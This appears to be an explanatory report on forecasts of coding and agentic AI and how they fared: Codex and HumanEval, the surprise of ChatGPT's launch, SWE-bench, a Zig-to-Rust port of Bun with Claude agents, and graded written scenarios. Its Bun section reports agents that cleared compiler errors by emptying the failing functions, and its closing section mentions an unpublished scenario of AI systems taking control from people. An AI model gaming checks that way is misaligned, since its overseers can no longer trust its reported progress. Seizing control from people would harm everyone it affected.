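# Forecasts of coding and agentic AI before and after ChatGPT, and how accurate they were

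## From code completion to chatbots to coding agents, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of coding and agentic AI are predictions about when computers would write software from a description and carry out long tasks without a person steering each step. Most concern language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training can adapt them to answering questions, writing code or using tools. Programmers first used language models in code completion tools, which suggest the next lines as a person types. Chatbots then brought language models to the general public. Coding agents, the latest form, plan changes, edit files, run programs and correct their errors over many steps with little human input.

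In 2021, when language models began to write working code, some observers expected software tools and coding agents to be their first large use. Instead, a general chatbot reached the public first, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Agents that people could trust with substantial programming arrived about three years later. Judging who foresaw this requires a timeline of events and an agreed way to score forecasts.

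### Predicting text and code, 2020 to early 2022

The sequence starts in May 2020 with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. To get a task done, a user wrote the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the answer, usually with ten to a hundred worked examples at the top. Given such examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and five-digit numbers with 9 to 10%. It turned fewer than one in a hundred reversed words back into the original, partly because it receives text in chunks of about 0.7 of a word rather than letter by letter.

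GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, even though nobody had trained it specifically to program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues followed this up in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They created Codex by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, the website where programmers store and share their work.

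The Codex team measured this with HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 164 problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description in English, the model writes the body, and a few automatic tests check whether the code works. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already had solutions to many published puzzles. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

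The number of attempts matters a great deal here. With 100 attempts per problem, and credit if any one of them passed, Codex reached 70.2%. Chen and colleagues called this measure pass@k. They generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. If 20 of the 200 programs are right, pass@1 is 10% but pass@10 is about 66%.

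When asked for a function that adds one to every number in a list, Codex passed in about nine attempts out of ten. It failed on a task that looks hardly any harder. Asked to take four numbers x, y, z and w, add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four, it left w unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on chains of simple text operations, such as "convert to lowercase", and found that each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. By contrast, a person who can chain two such operations can generally chain ten.

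GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, at almost the same time as the paper came out. Copilot was a code completion tool that ran on Codex and suggested whole lines or functions as the user typed. On 10 August, OpenAI (2021) began letting outside developers build on Codex itself in a private test. Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, as Visual Studio Magazine reported in *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022).

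Meanwhile DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had aimed at harder problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, entered their system in simulated programming contests, where contestants have to find an algorithm for a problem described in a page of prose. AlphaCode generated a very large number of candidate programs, ran them on the problem's example tests, discarded those that failed, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. Over ten contests it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. One problem it solved was to determine whether a typist could produce one string while typing another, by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. On a separate set of unseen contest problems, it solved 34.2% with ten submissions per problem.

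### Following instructions, 2022 and 2023

All of these systems continued a text and did not reliably do what a user asked. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction of text, since lists of similar questions are common on the internet.

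*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The team then used trial and error (reinforcement learning) to adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

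This extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore suggested that it mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. This is an example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through training, prompting or the software around it. Elicitation makes abilities hard to date, because a model can have one for a year or more before anybody finds a convenient way to elicit it.

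InstructGPT could explain the moon landing but could not be relied on to correct a false premise. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, it replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT, given the same request, replied that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI (2022) printed both answers in its launch post for ChatGPT. It trained ChatGPT by the same method as InstructGPT, except that the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both user and assistant, and ranked alternative versions of single replies taken from chats with the model. ChatGPT's underlying model had finished training in early 2022.

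In one example from the launch post, a user pasted in part of a program and asked why an error never surfaced. After a request for more detail, ChatGPT answered that the program never closed a certain channel (a pipe between parts of the program), although the pasted code contained an instruction to close it. ChatGPT could not run the code to check.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it solved 67% of HumanEval, against 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-4's estimated contest rating was 392, below the fifth percentile, while Li and colleagues had estimated 1238 for AlphaCode a year earlier. The two tests used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but AlphaCode, a specialised system that could generate and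 discard programs in bulk, did far better in contests than GPT-4, a stronger general model answering largely on its own. Anyone forecasting how well "the best AI" will program therefore has to specify which kind of system they mean.

### Reasoning and acting in a loop, 2024 to 2026

Contest puzzles fit on a page, but ordinary programming mostly means changing a large program that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 real problems that users had reported on GitHub in twelve Python projects. The model has to fix each problem by editing the project. The best model in that first test, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. Many later forecasts refer to SWE-bench Verified, which uses 500 of these problems and scores a model by whether its fixes pass tests.

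Two technical changes raised such scores. One was the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model proposes the next command. The start-up Cognition announced an early product of this kind, Devin, on 12 March 2024 (Wu, 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*). Devin had a command line and other standard developer tools. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), it resolved 13.86% of the SWE-bench problems, far above earlier results.

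The other change was reasoning before answering. Prompting a model to write out its steps already helped, and OpenAI used such prompts when GPT-4 scored 92% on grade-school mathematics problems. In September 2024 the company released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. This kind of care greatly improves the odds of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can never repair a mistake, finishes fifty steps about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61% of the time.

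In 2025 coding agents became ordinary products. OpenAI released Codex CLI, an agent that runs on the programmer's own computer, on 16 April, and a cloud version that works on many tasks in parallel on 16 May. Both reuse the name of OpenAI's 2021 model, which can confuse readers of old predictions about "Codex". A typical job was to fix a reported bug in an existing project and run the tests. Agents could not yet be relied on to translate a whole large program into another programming language.

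*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun, which Sumner had built, is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun regularly crashed because memory was released twice or not at all. Rust rules out many such errors before a program runs. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. With Claude, he did it in 11 days.

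Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should be translated into the other, then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for faults, and another made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once. Claude then worked through some 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. Sumner merged the new version when Bun's whole existing test suite passed on all six platforms. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

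The agents could not have done this alone. Early on, copies of Claude overwrote each other's work, and some dealt with compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed its instructions when such problems arose. The finished version also introduced 19 known bugs, which have since been fixed. In one of them, a necessary line of code was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the program worked for its developers but failed for some users.

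Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an unreleased Anthropic model. But the code is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun inside it. A better reason for caution is that the agents had the old program as an exact specification and more than a million automatic checks to catch their mistakes, and few large software projects start with either.

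### What a forecast can be about

"AI will write code by 2025" could be true or false depending on what it means, and people who argue about old predictions often interpret them differently. It helps to distinguish four interpretations.

A forecast can concern ability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions. It might predict how much of HumanEval a model will solve, or its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that it can finish half the time. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its HumanEval results, made by extending a curve fitted to models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were close, except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

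That curve doesn't show the form in which people get the ability, such as a completion tool inside an editor, a chat window, or an agent with a command line. The model beneath ChatGPT existed for most of 2022 before the chat window did, so a perfect forecast of ability for that year could still have missed the year's main event, the release of ChatGPT. The next section discusses why so many informed people missed it.

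Forecasting how many people will use a product is separate from forecasting what it can do or how it will be packaged. Before ChatGPT's release, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, according to an account that Willison quoted on his blog. The highest guess was 100,000, a tenth of the million who came within five days, even though the employees had the finished product and knew what it could do and how it was packaged.

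Economic effect is the furthest from what benchmarks measure. Chen and colleagues thought in 2021 that Codex might make software somewhat cheaper to produce, but that the gain could be limited because engineers spend much of their day on tasks other than coding, such as conferring with colleagues and writing specifications. They expected larger effects over time as models improved. Economic effect is hard to measure even when the facts are known. The port of Bun appears to have delivered three years of skilled labour for $165,000, but Sumner wrote that the team would never have attempted it without AI. By his account, the port replaced no one's work, and its value lies in the bugs that Bun's users no longer encounter.

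### Grading a forecast

To grade a forecast, someone first has to decide what happened, which is called resolving the question. Careful organisers write the rules for this beforehand, including the deadline, the data source and what counts. Suppose a question had asked whether a language model would solve half of the problems in HumanEval by the end of 2021. Based on Codex's results, the answer would be no if the model got one attempt per problem and yes if it got a hundred. Essays and interviews rarely come with such rules, so anyone who checks their forecasts years later has to interpret them, and a generous reader will count more of them as correct than a strict one.

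Reports usually summarize a group's forecasts with the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect an event in 2025, 2026, 2028, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2028, while the average is almost 2035 because of the one person who answered 2060. The median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree, so a good report also gives a range. A single forecaster can give a range too, such as one that should contain the true answer eight times in ten.

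That "eight times in ten" describes calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

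The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and the willingness to distinguish one case from another. For N questions, with stated probability p and outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Take two people who gave 10% and 60% to the same event:

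| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The event happened, so the second person did much better. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

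Now suppose both forecasters repeated their forecasts for nine more events, none of which happened. The person who said 10% each time averages (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. The person who said 60% averages (0.16 + 9 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Someone who judged them on the first event alone would have chosen the less accurate forecaster.

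## Why ChatGPT surprised people who expected AI to write code

The programming model Codex and the preview of GitHub Copilot came out in the summer of 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then, GitHub was already charging for Copilot. People who expected language models to write code had therefore already been right, at least about short functions. If ChatGPT surprised them, they must have misjudged how soon a general chatbot would reach the public, how good it would be or how many people would want it.

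### What people had predicted about programming

Predictions about programming from this period rarely included a year. Even the Codex paper gave no date for the larger economic effects it predicted.

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor who had founded an AI start-up, went much further in an essay called "The End of Programming". According to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM, Welsh thought the traditional idea of writing a program was "headed for extinction", and compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. He expected trained AI systems to replace most software, and AI to write whatever ordinary programs people still needed.

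The essay appeared in the magazine's January 2023 issue, a few weeks after ChatGPT, but Welsh's examples were Copilot and image generators. He wrote that he would be amazed if computer science still centred on hand-written programs in 30 years, or even 10. By February 2023 he expected programming to end within three years. The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023) reported the talk in which he said this and named ChatGPT alongside Copilot as the start of this change. The two predictions differ slightly, so they are only loosely comparable, but Welsh seems to have taken ChatGPT as support for what he already believed. The three years ended in February 2026. Sumner's port of Bun, published that year, still took 11 days of supervision by someone who knew the program well.

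Joe McKendrick, an industry analyst, replied to Welsh at the end of December 2022 in SmartPlanet's *It's the end of programming as we know it -- again*. He pointed out that earlier inventions were also supposed to automate programming or let ordinary users do it. Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again* lists several of his examples, including CASE tools, which generated code from diagrams. Yet McKendrick wrote that developers were busier than ever. He conceded that AI might finally make low-level coding obsolete. He therefore disagreed with Welsh mostly about the economic effect, and much less about what models would be able to do.

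Neither man recorded any surprise at ChatGPT. OpenAI's own work in 2022 is better evidence that informed people favoured specialised tools, including coding tools. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on products for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those products failed to catch on with staff.

Nick Turley, later ChatGPT's head of product, was one of the volunteers who built such prototypes. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview he gave in 2025, they tried meeting bots and coding tools, but each time the testers used the prototype for everything else the model could do. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes how OpenAI still debated whether to launch a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and how John Schulman, an OpenAI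 cofounder, argued for keeping the product general.

### What OpenAI expected of the launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a single tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. The day before, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times story cited in Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Turley's team expected to collect some early data and then wind the product down.

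Willison (2023) quotes a betting pool in which the employees' highest guess was 100,000 users. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. These may have been two separate polls. ChatGPT reached a million users in its first five days, at least 20 times most of the Slack guesses, and had more than 30 million after two months.

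The staff had reasons for their caution. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a bot that generated false research, after a disastrous launch. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in the year, and hardly anyone noticed. About 50 friends and relatives had been trying the ChatGPT prototype, and Liam Fedus, who worked on it, recalled that about five of them (10%) used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw these figures as a sign that people would keep using ChatGPT, but they could hardly have predicted from 50 acquaintances whether it would attract thousands of users or millions.

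OpenAI's staff may also have expected less of ChatGPT because they were comparing it with GPT-4, a better model that the public had never seen. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022. The staff got used to it and stopped thinking that GPT-3.5, the model for the planned chatbot, was very good. Most of them doubted the launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that people who work on the models all day forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. The public was comparing ChatGPT with the chatbots it already knew.

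These people underestimated adoption. Schulman told Heaven that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become as popular with the mainstream as it did. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on getting models to do what users want, said three months after the launch that the team still didn't understand what was driving its popularity.

### What surprised researchers outside OpenAI

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind language models. On 25 July 2023 he told a United States Senate subcommittee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT" (hearing record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He was impressed that it had become hard to tell whether one was talking to a person or a machine.

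Bengio (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the method was not revolutionary, but that he had not expected so much ability to come from combining it with very large amounts of data and computing power. He had previously thought that AI would take between a few decades and a century to match people at most mental tasks, and he now thought it would take between a few years and a couple of decades. In this report's terms, he had misjudged ability, and the ability he described was conversation rather than programming.

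Before ChatGPT, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had publicly expressed a low opinion of language models. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he described asking GPT-3 absurd questions with a colleague. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and toast and fruit as what fried eggs typically eat for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because nothing in them indicated that the questions made no sense. He thought conscious machines were at least decades away, but added that his forecasting record wasn't impressive.

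*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of an interview posted in June 2023, in which Hofstadter said that the accelerating progress in AI had "completely caught me off guard". He used to feel that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and he had never imagined that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

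The contrast is weaker than it may seem, because Hofstadter's earlier essay was about consciousness, which is a different question from what a model can do. In the interview he said his change of mind took about twenty years and traced it through chess, Go, machine translation and chatbots. According to the introduction to the transcript, he had been voicing such fears in private since at least 2014. His trick questions show how testing the current model can mislead a forecaster. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to challenge false premises, such as the one about Columbus arriving in 2015, so GPT-3's failures on such questions were a poor guide to its successors.

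The evidence closest to programming comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research. In *Language models surprised us*, an August 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper, she wrote that many researchers had told her they were surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason, even though they had already used the free version of ChatGPT. If they had expected AI to write code, they had expected it to do so less well or later. Cotra gives no names or numbers, and people who talk to a grantmaker known to be interested in fast AI progress aren't a random sample. But GPT-4 also did things that researchers surveyed in mid-2022 had expected to take years, which is consistent with her account.

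These people therefore made two different mistakes. OpenAI's employees knew what the product could do but underestimated demand for it, while Bengio and the researchers Cotra spoke to underestimated its abilities. A better forecast of benchmark scores might have helped Bengio, but it would have done little to help Brockman predict demand.

### An old model in a new package

OpenAI's staff mostly attributed the surprise to how the technology was packaged. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT was "fundamentally the same technology" the company already offered through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman added that the models' raw ability did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks.

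Before ChatGPT, most people who wanted to use these models had to write software or find a test page meant for developers. With ChatGPT, they could type a question into a free chat window and ask again if the answer missed the point. Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had a large positive effect, so some of what looked like packaging was elicitation, or drawing out abilities the model already had.

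This partly explains Bengio's surprise. Much of what struck him in 2023 had been available through the API in 2022, where few people outside the industry would have seen it. It doesn't explain the guesses inside OpenAI, whose staff had used the chat window themselves. A chat window also wasn't enough by itself, or the demonstration at Microsoft's conference would have attracted more attention.

Although the pieces were all available, no outside company assembled them first, partly because OpenAI's rules had long prohibited most of the more interesting uses of chatbots. OpenAI also had evidence that outsiders lacked. Altman told Stratechery that developers kept chatting with the model on the test page simply because they found it interesting. This suggested a product to OpenAI, but outside forecasters had no way to count those conversations.

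### Watching benchmarks instead of products

Forecasters watched benchmark scores, but if Schulman was right that the scores barely moved, nobody could have predicted ChatGPT from them. None of the six questions in the 2021 contest that Planned Obsolescence describes was about a product or its users. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario is the subject of the next section, did think about products and predicted popular chatbots.

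Focusing on the wrong quantity explains only part of the surprise. The 2021 forecasters overlooked products, but they also underestimated ability, predicting much too little progress on benchmarks. OpenAI's employees did try to predict how many people would use ChatGPT, and they guessed far too low. They had few useful cases to reason from. The team thought of chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedent, and anyone forecasting from the record of past chatbots would also have guessed low.

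### Code as the natural first market

People had sensible reasons to expect code to come first. A computer can run a program and check the result, which is how AlphaCode filtered out most of its wrong answers. Programmers also make good customers, because their time is expensive and they already buy tools. GitHub acted on this by selling Copilot for $10 a month.

People who reasoned this way were right that a coding product would arrive first. Copilot had been on general sale for about five months when ChatGPT came out. But they said little about how many people would want something that could answer any question, and far more people can ask a question than can use a programming tool.

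Automatic checking also seems to have been less important than it first appeared. Altman told Stratechery that GPT-3 had supported real businesses in only one field, copywriting. No test can tell whether an advertising slogan is good, but a person can do the checking that tests do for code by quickly reading several drafts, choosing one and perhaps rewriting it.

Chat and coding were also compatible, as the debugging example in OpenAI's launch post showed. People who had expected a coding assistant got one in ChatGPT, along with much else they hadn't expected. This may be partly why someone like Welsh could treat the chatbot as confirmation.

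### Conversation tolerates errors that agents cannot

The remaining explanation is that mistakes usually do less harm in a conversation than in agentic work. A wrong answer in a conversation usually wastes a minute of the user's time. Turley told The Verge that ChatGPT's early users were comfortable with its limits because they knew to double-check its answers and how to phrase requests to avoid trouble. An agent working through a long task without supervision can carry an early error into everything that follows.

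Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent (a mistake on one doesn't change the odds on the next), and that a single mistake ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

$$p^n$$

With p = 0.95, this gives the 8% already mentioned for fifty steps and about 60% for ten. To finish half of its fifty-step tasks, an agent would need to get about 98.6% of steps right, which means one error in about 70 steps instead of one in 20. A model that seems nearly reliable in conversation can therefore be almost useless as an agent, and an improvement too small for a chat user to notice can make it a much better agent.

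The result depends on the assumptions as much as on the 95%. If the agent can run tests and repair four out of five of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99% per step. The assumption that errors are independent also matters. If the model makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and gets only half the steps right on the tenth, it still averages 95% per step, but it finishes nine of the tasks and has almost no chance of finishing the tenth.

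| Steps in the task | Independent errors, no repair | Independent errors, four in five repaired | Errors concentrated in one task in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 90% |

Real agents probably fall somewhere between these cases. A model that misunderstands a program at the start is likely to make a series of related mistakes, so its errors aren't independent. Some steps are also much harder than others. The 8% is therefore an illustration of how errors can build up, not a measurement of 2022 models.

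The argument fits the order of events fairly well. Copilot and ChatGPT both let a person check each output before using it, and both found users with the models available in 2021 and 2022. Agents remove that person from most steps, and they took about three years longer to find users. In the meantime, it was easy enough to build an agent that could take actions. Bengio pointed out in July 2023 that AutoGPT, which ran a model like ChatGPT in a loop, could act on the internet with no human involved. But in March 2024 Devin still failed on about 86% of the problems in its SWE-bench test.

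Published results gave forecasters good reason in 2021 to expect assistants before agents. Codex's pass rate fell much faster with each chained text operation than it would have at 95% reliability per step. Even if the rate only halved with each operation, ten more operations would cut it to about a thousandth of its original value. But this result gave forecasters no basis for choosing between a code completion tool and a chatbot, because a person checks the output of both. It therefore explains why agents came late better than it explains why ChatGPT became so popular.

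### The view that little of this was surprising

Some people think that anyone who had followed language models closely had little reason to be surprised by ChatGPT. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* compared it to the Netscape browser and the iPod, which brought existing technology to a mass public. Leike likewise remarked that ChatGPT was not a fundamentally more capable model. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, started a series of AI interviews with two investors. He later told Altman he had done so because nobody knew about this technology and people needed to build products with it.

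This view is well supported when it comes to the models' abilities, since a person who tried OpenAI's models through the API during 2022 would have learned much of what the public learned in December. But people who followed the models closely could still be wrong about demand, as OpenAI's own employees were. They could also be wrong about ability. Bengio knew the method as well as almost anyone, but he didn't foresee how well it would work with more data and computing power. The researchers Cotra mentions had already used ChatGPT when GPT-4's programming ability surprised them.

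Altman is perhaps the best example of someone who expected the general idea to succeed. On launch day he tweeted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think", in a thread that Willison reproduces. He attached no number or date to this prediction, and he later told Stratechery that nobody, himself included, had expected ChatGPT to do as well as it did.

Recollections like this one should be treated with some care. In the Stratechery interview, more than two years after the launch, Altman remembered most people opposing it until he said "Let's do it". Fedus and Christina Kim, another OpenAI researcher, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, with Altman also in favour. Both versions may be partly true, but each credits somebody with foresight after the outcome was known. Bengio's surprise also helped his case when he urged senators to regulate AI quickly. But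 experts don't usually gain by admitting that they were wrong, which is a reason to believe him.

Brockman's prediction, the employees' guesses and Hofstadter's essay on GPT-3 are more useful evidence because they date from before the outcome. Hofstadter published his essay at the time, but the guesses came out later through journalists. We can learn from testimony after the event which part of the outcome a person hadn't expected, but not what probability they would have given it beforehand. Someone who had put the chance of a hugely popular chatbot in 2022 at 10% would have been right to be surprised by ChatGPT, and could still have been well calibrated.

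It also cannot show how common surprise was. Journalists and senators sought out people who could describe a striking change of mind, and someone who had expected a popular chatbot had less to tell them. Estimating what share of informed people expected one would require forecasts they had written before November 2022.

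## Written scenarios checked year by year

One such forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 6 August 2021), describes the next five years of AI as if they had already happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history were true, and continued this way to 2026. He made each year as realistic as he could, but fully expected the world to diverge from the story quickly. Once the years have passed, anyone can check such a story against what happened.

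### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* describes a 2022 in which several companies have models trained on both images and text, and have turned some of these models into chatbots. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals find them shallow and they have few important uses. Developers also start linking many requests to a model into what Kokotajlo called a bureaucracy, but these don't work well yet. If a user said "Buy me a USB stick", the bureaucracy would pass the job to a "smart buyer" part, which would compare prices and make the purchase. A "web dev" part would build a personal website from the user's files.

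In the scenario, training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023. Everyone expects AI assistants soon, but most of the new apps don't work. The excitement fades in 2024, when chatbots already have most of the users they will get. Models now write notes to themselves as they work, but they get distracted, and for most tasks nobody can get an AI bureaucracy to work acceptably every time.

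In the scenario, developers have stopped competing on model size by 2025 and let their models run for longer before answering. They also train whole AI bureaucracies by trial and error, and one of these bureaucracies plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. The same training method finally produces useful assistants in 2026, when hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots.

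Kokotajlo had the order of events right, with paid chatbots in 2022 and dependable agents about four years later. In a note he added after ChatGPT's launch, he wrote that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about having centred the story on chatbots. But he underestimated chatbots, which he described as a pastime whose growth would slow by 2024.

Programming plays only a small part in the 2021 story. It correctly predicted that agents would lag behind chatbots by several years, but not that writing software would be the first major use of agents.

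### Grading the 2021 story

In February 2025 a reader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and marked each one. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) contains these results:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals are sums of the yearly rows, because the post's own total row has an addition error. The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Accuracy should fall as forecasts look further ahead, but each year has so few claims that two or three different verdicts would change the trend.

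The grader was most impressed by Kokotajlo's claim that by 2023 revenue would repay training costs within about a year, and by his estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. His worst misses were his predictions that chatbot use would level off and that many new factories would end the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened from 2022 to 2024, but none could make the most advanced chips. Overall, the grader thought Kokotajlo had done better on technical claims than on social ones, and had underestimated the models' abilities.

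These marks are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. The grader changed several marks after a discussion with Eli Lifland, who was by then writing a new scenario with Kokotajlo, so the grading was not fully independent. The grader also tried using OpenAI's o3-mini language model to mark the claims. Its correctness marks, on a scale of 0 to 2, differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, and it marked a claim about 2030 as though that year had passed.

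Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview with Clara Collier, published in Asterisk as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He was happiest with the order in which he had techniques appear. His "notes to self" correspond to the chains of reasoning that models now write before answering, and his bureaucracies correspond to scaffolds in which several copies of a model divide up a job and check each other's work. He had asked what the obvious next step would be once a given technology existed, and he thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

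Kokotajlo had predicted that AI propaganda would grow until the internet split into separate territories for different political camps, each with its own software. He later said he had probably been wrong about this, though he was unsure how much hidden propaganda there is. He also said he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

Kokotajlo's remaining miss, and the most important one for coding, was expecting developers to make agents by training language models on games. They instead trained them on mathematics, web research and programming problems. Meta did build a strong Diplomacy player, Cicero, but it appeared in 2022, three years earlier than he forecast, and had little influence on how later agents were developed. Kokotajlo was right that trial and error would turn chatbots into agents, but he didn't foresee that code would be one of the main things they trained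 on, even though a computer can check code automatically, just as it can score a game.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, was more generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda and the date of American controls on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 rather than 2024.

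None of these gradings cover the story's most extreme year, 2027, which Kokotajlo drafted but never published. In the draft, AI systems take control from people, and he found it hard to write. He disclosed this after ChatGPT's launch because he suspected that readers who thought an AI takeover was decades away had accepted the calmer years without noticing what they led to.

### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

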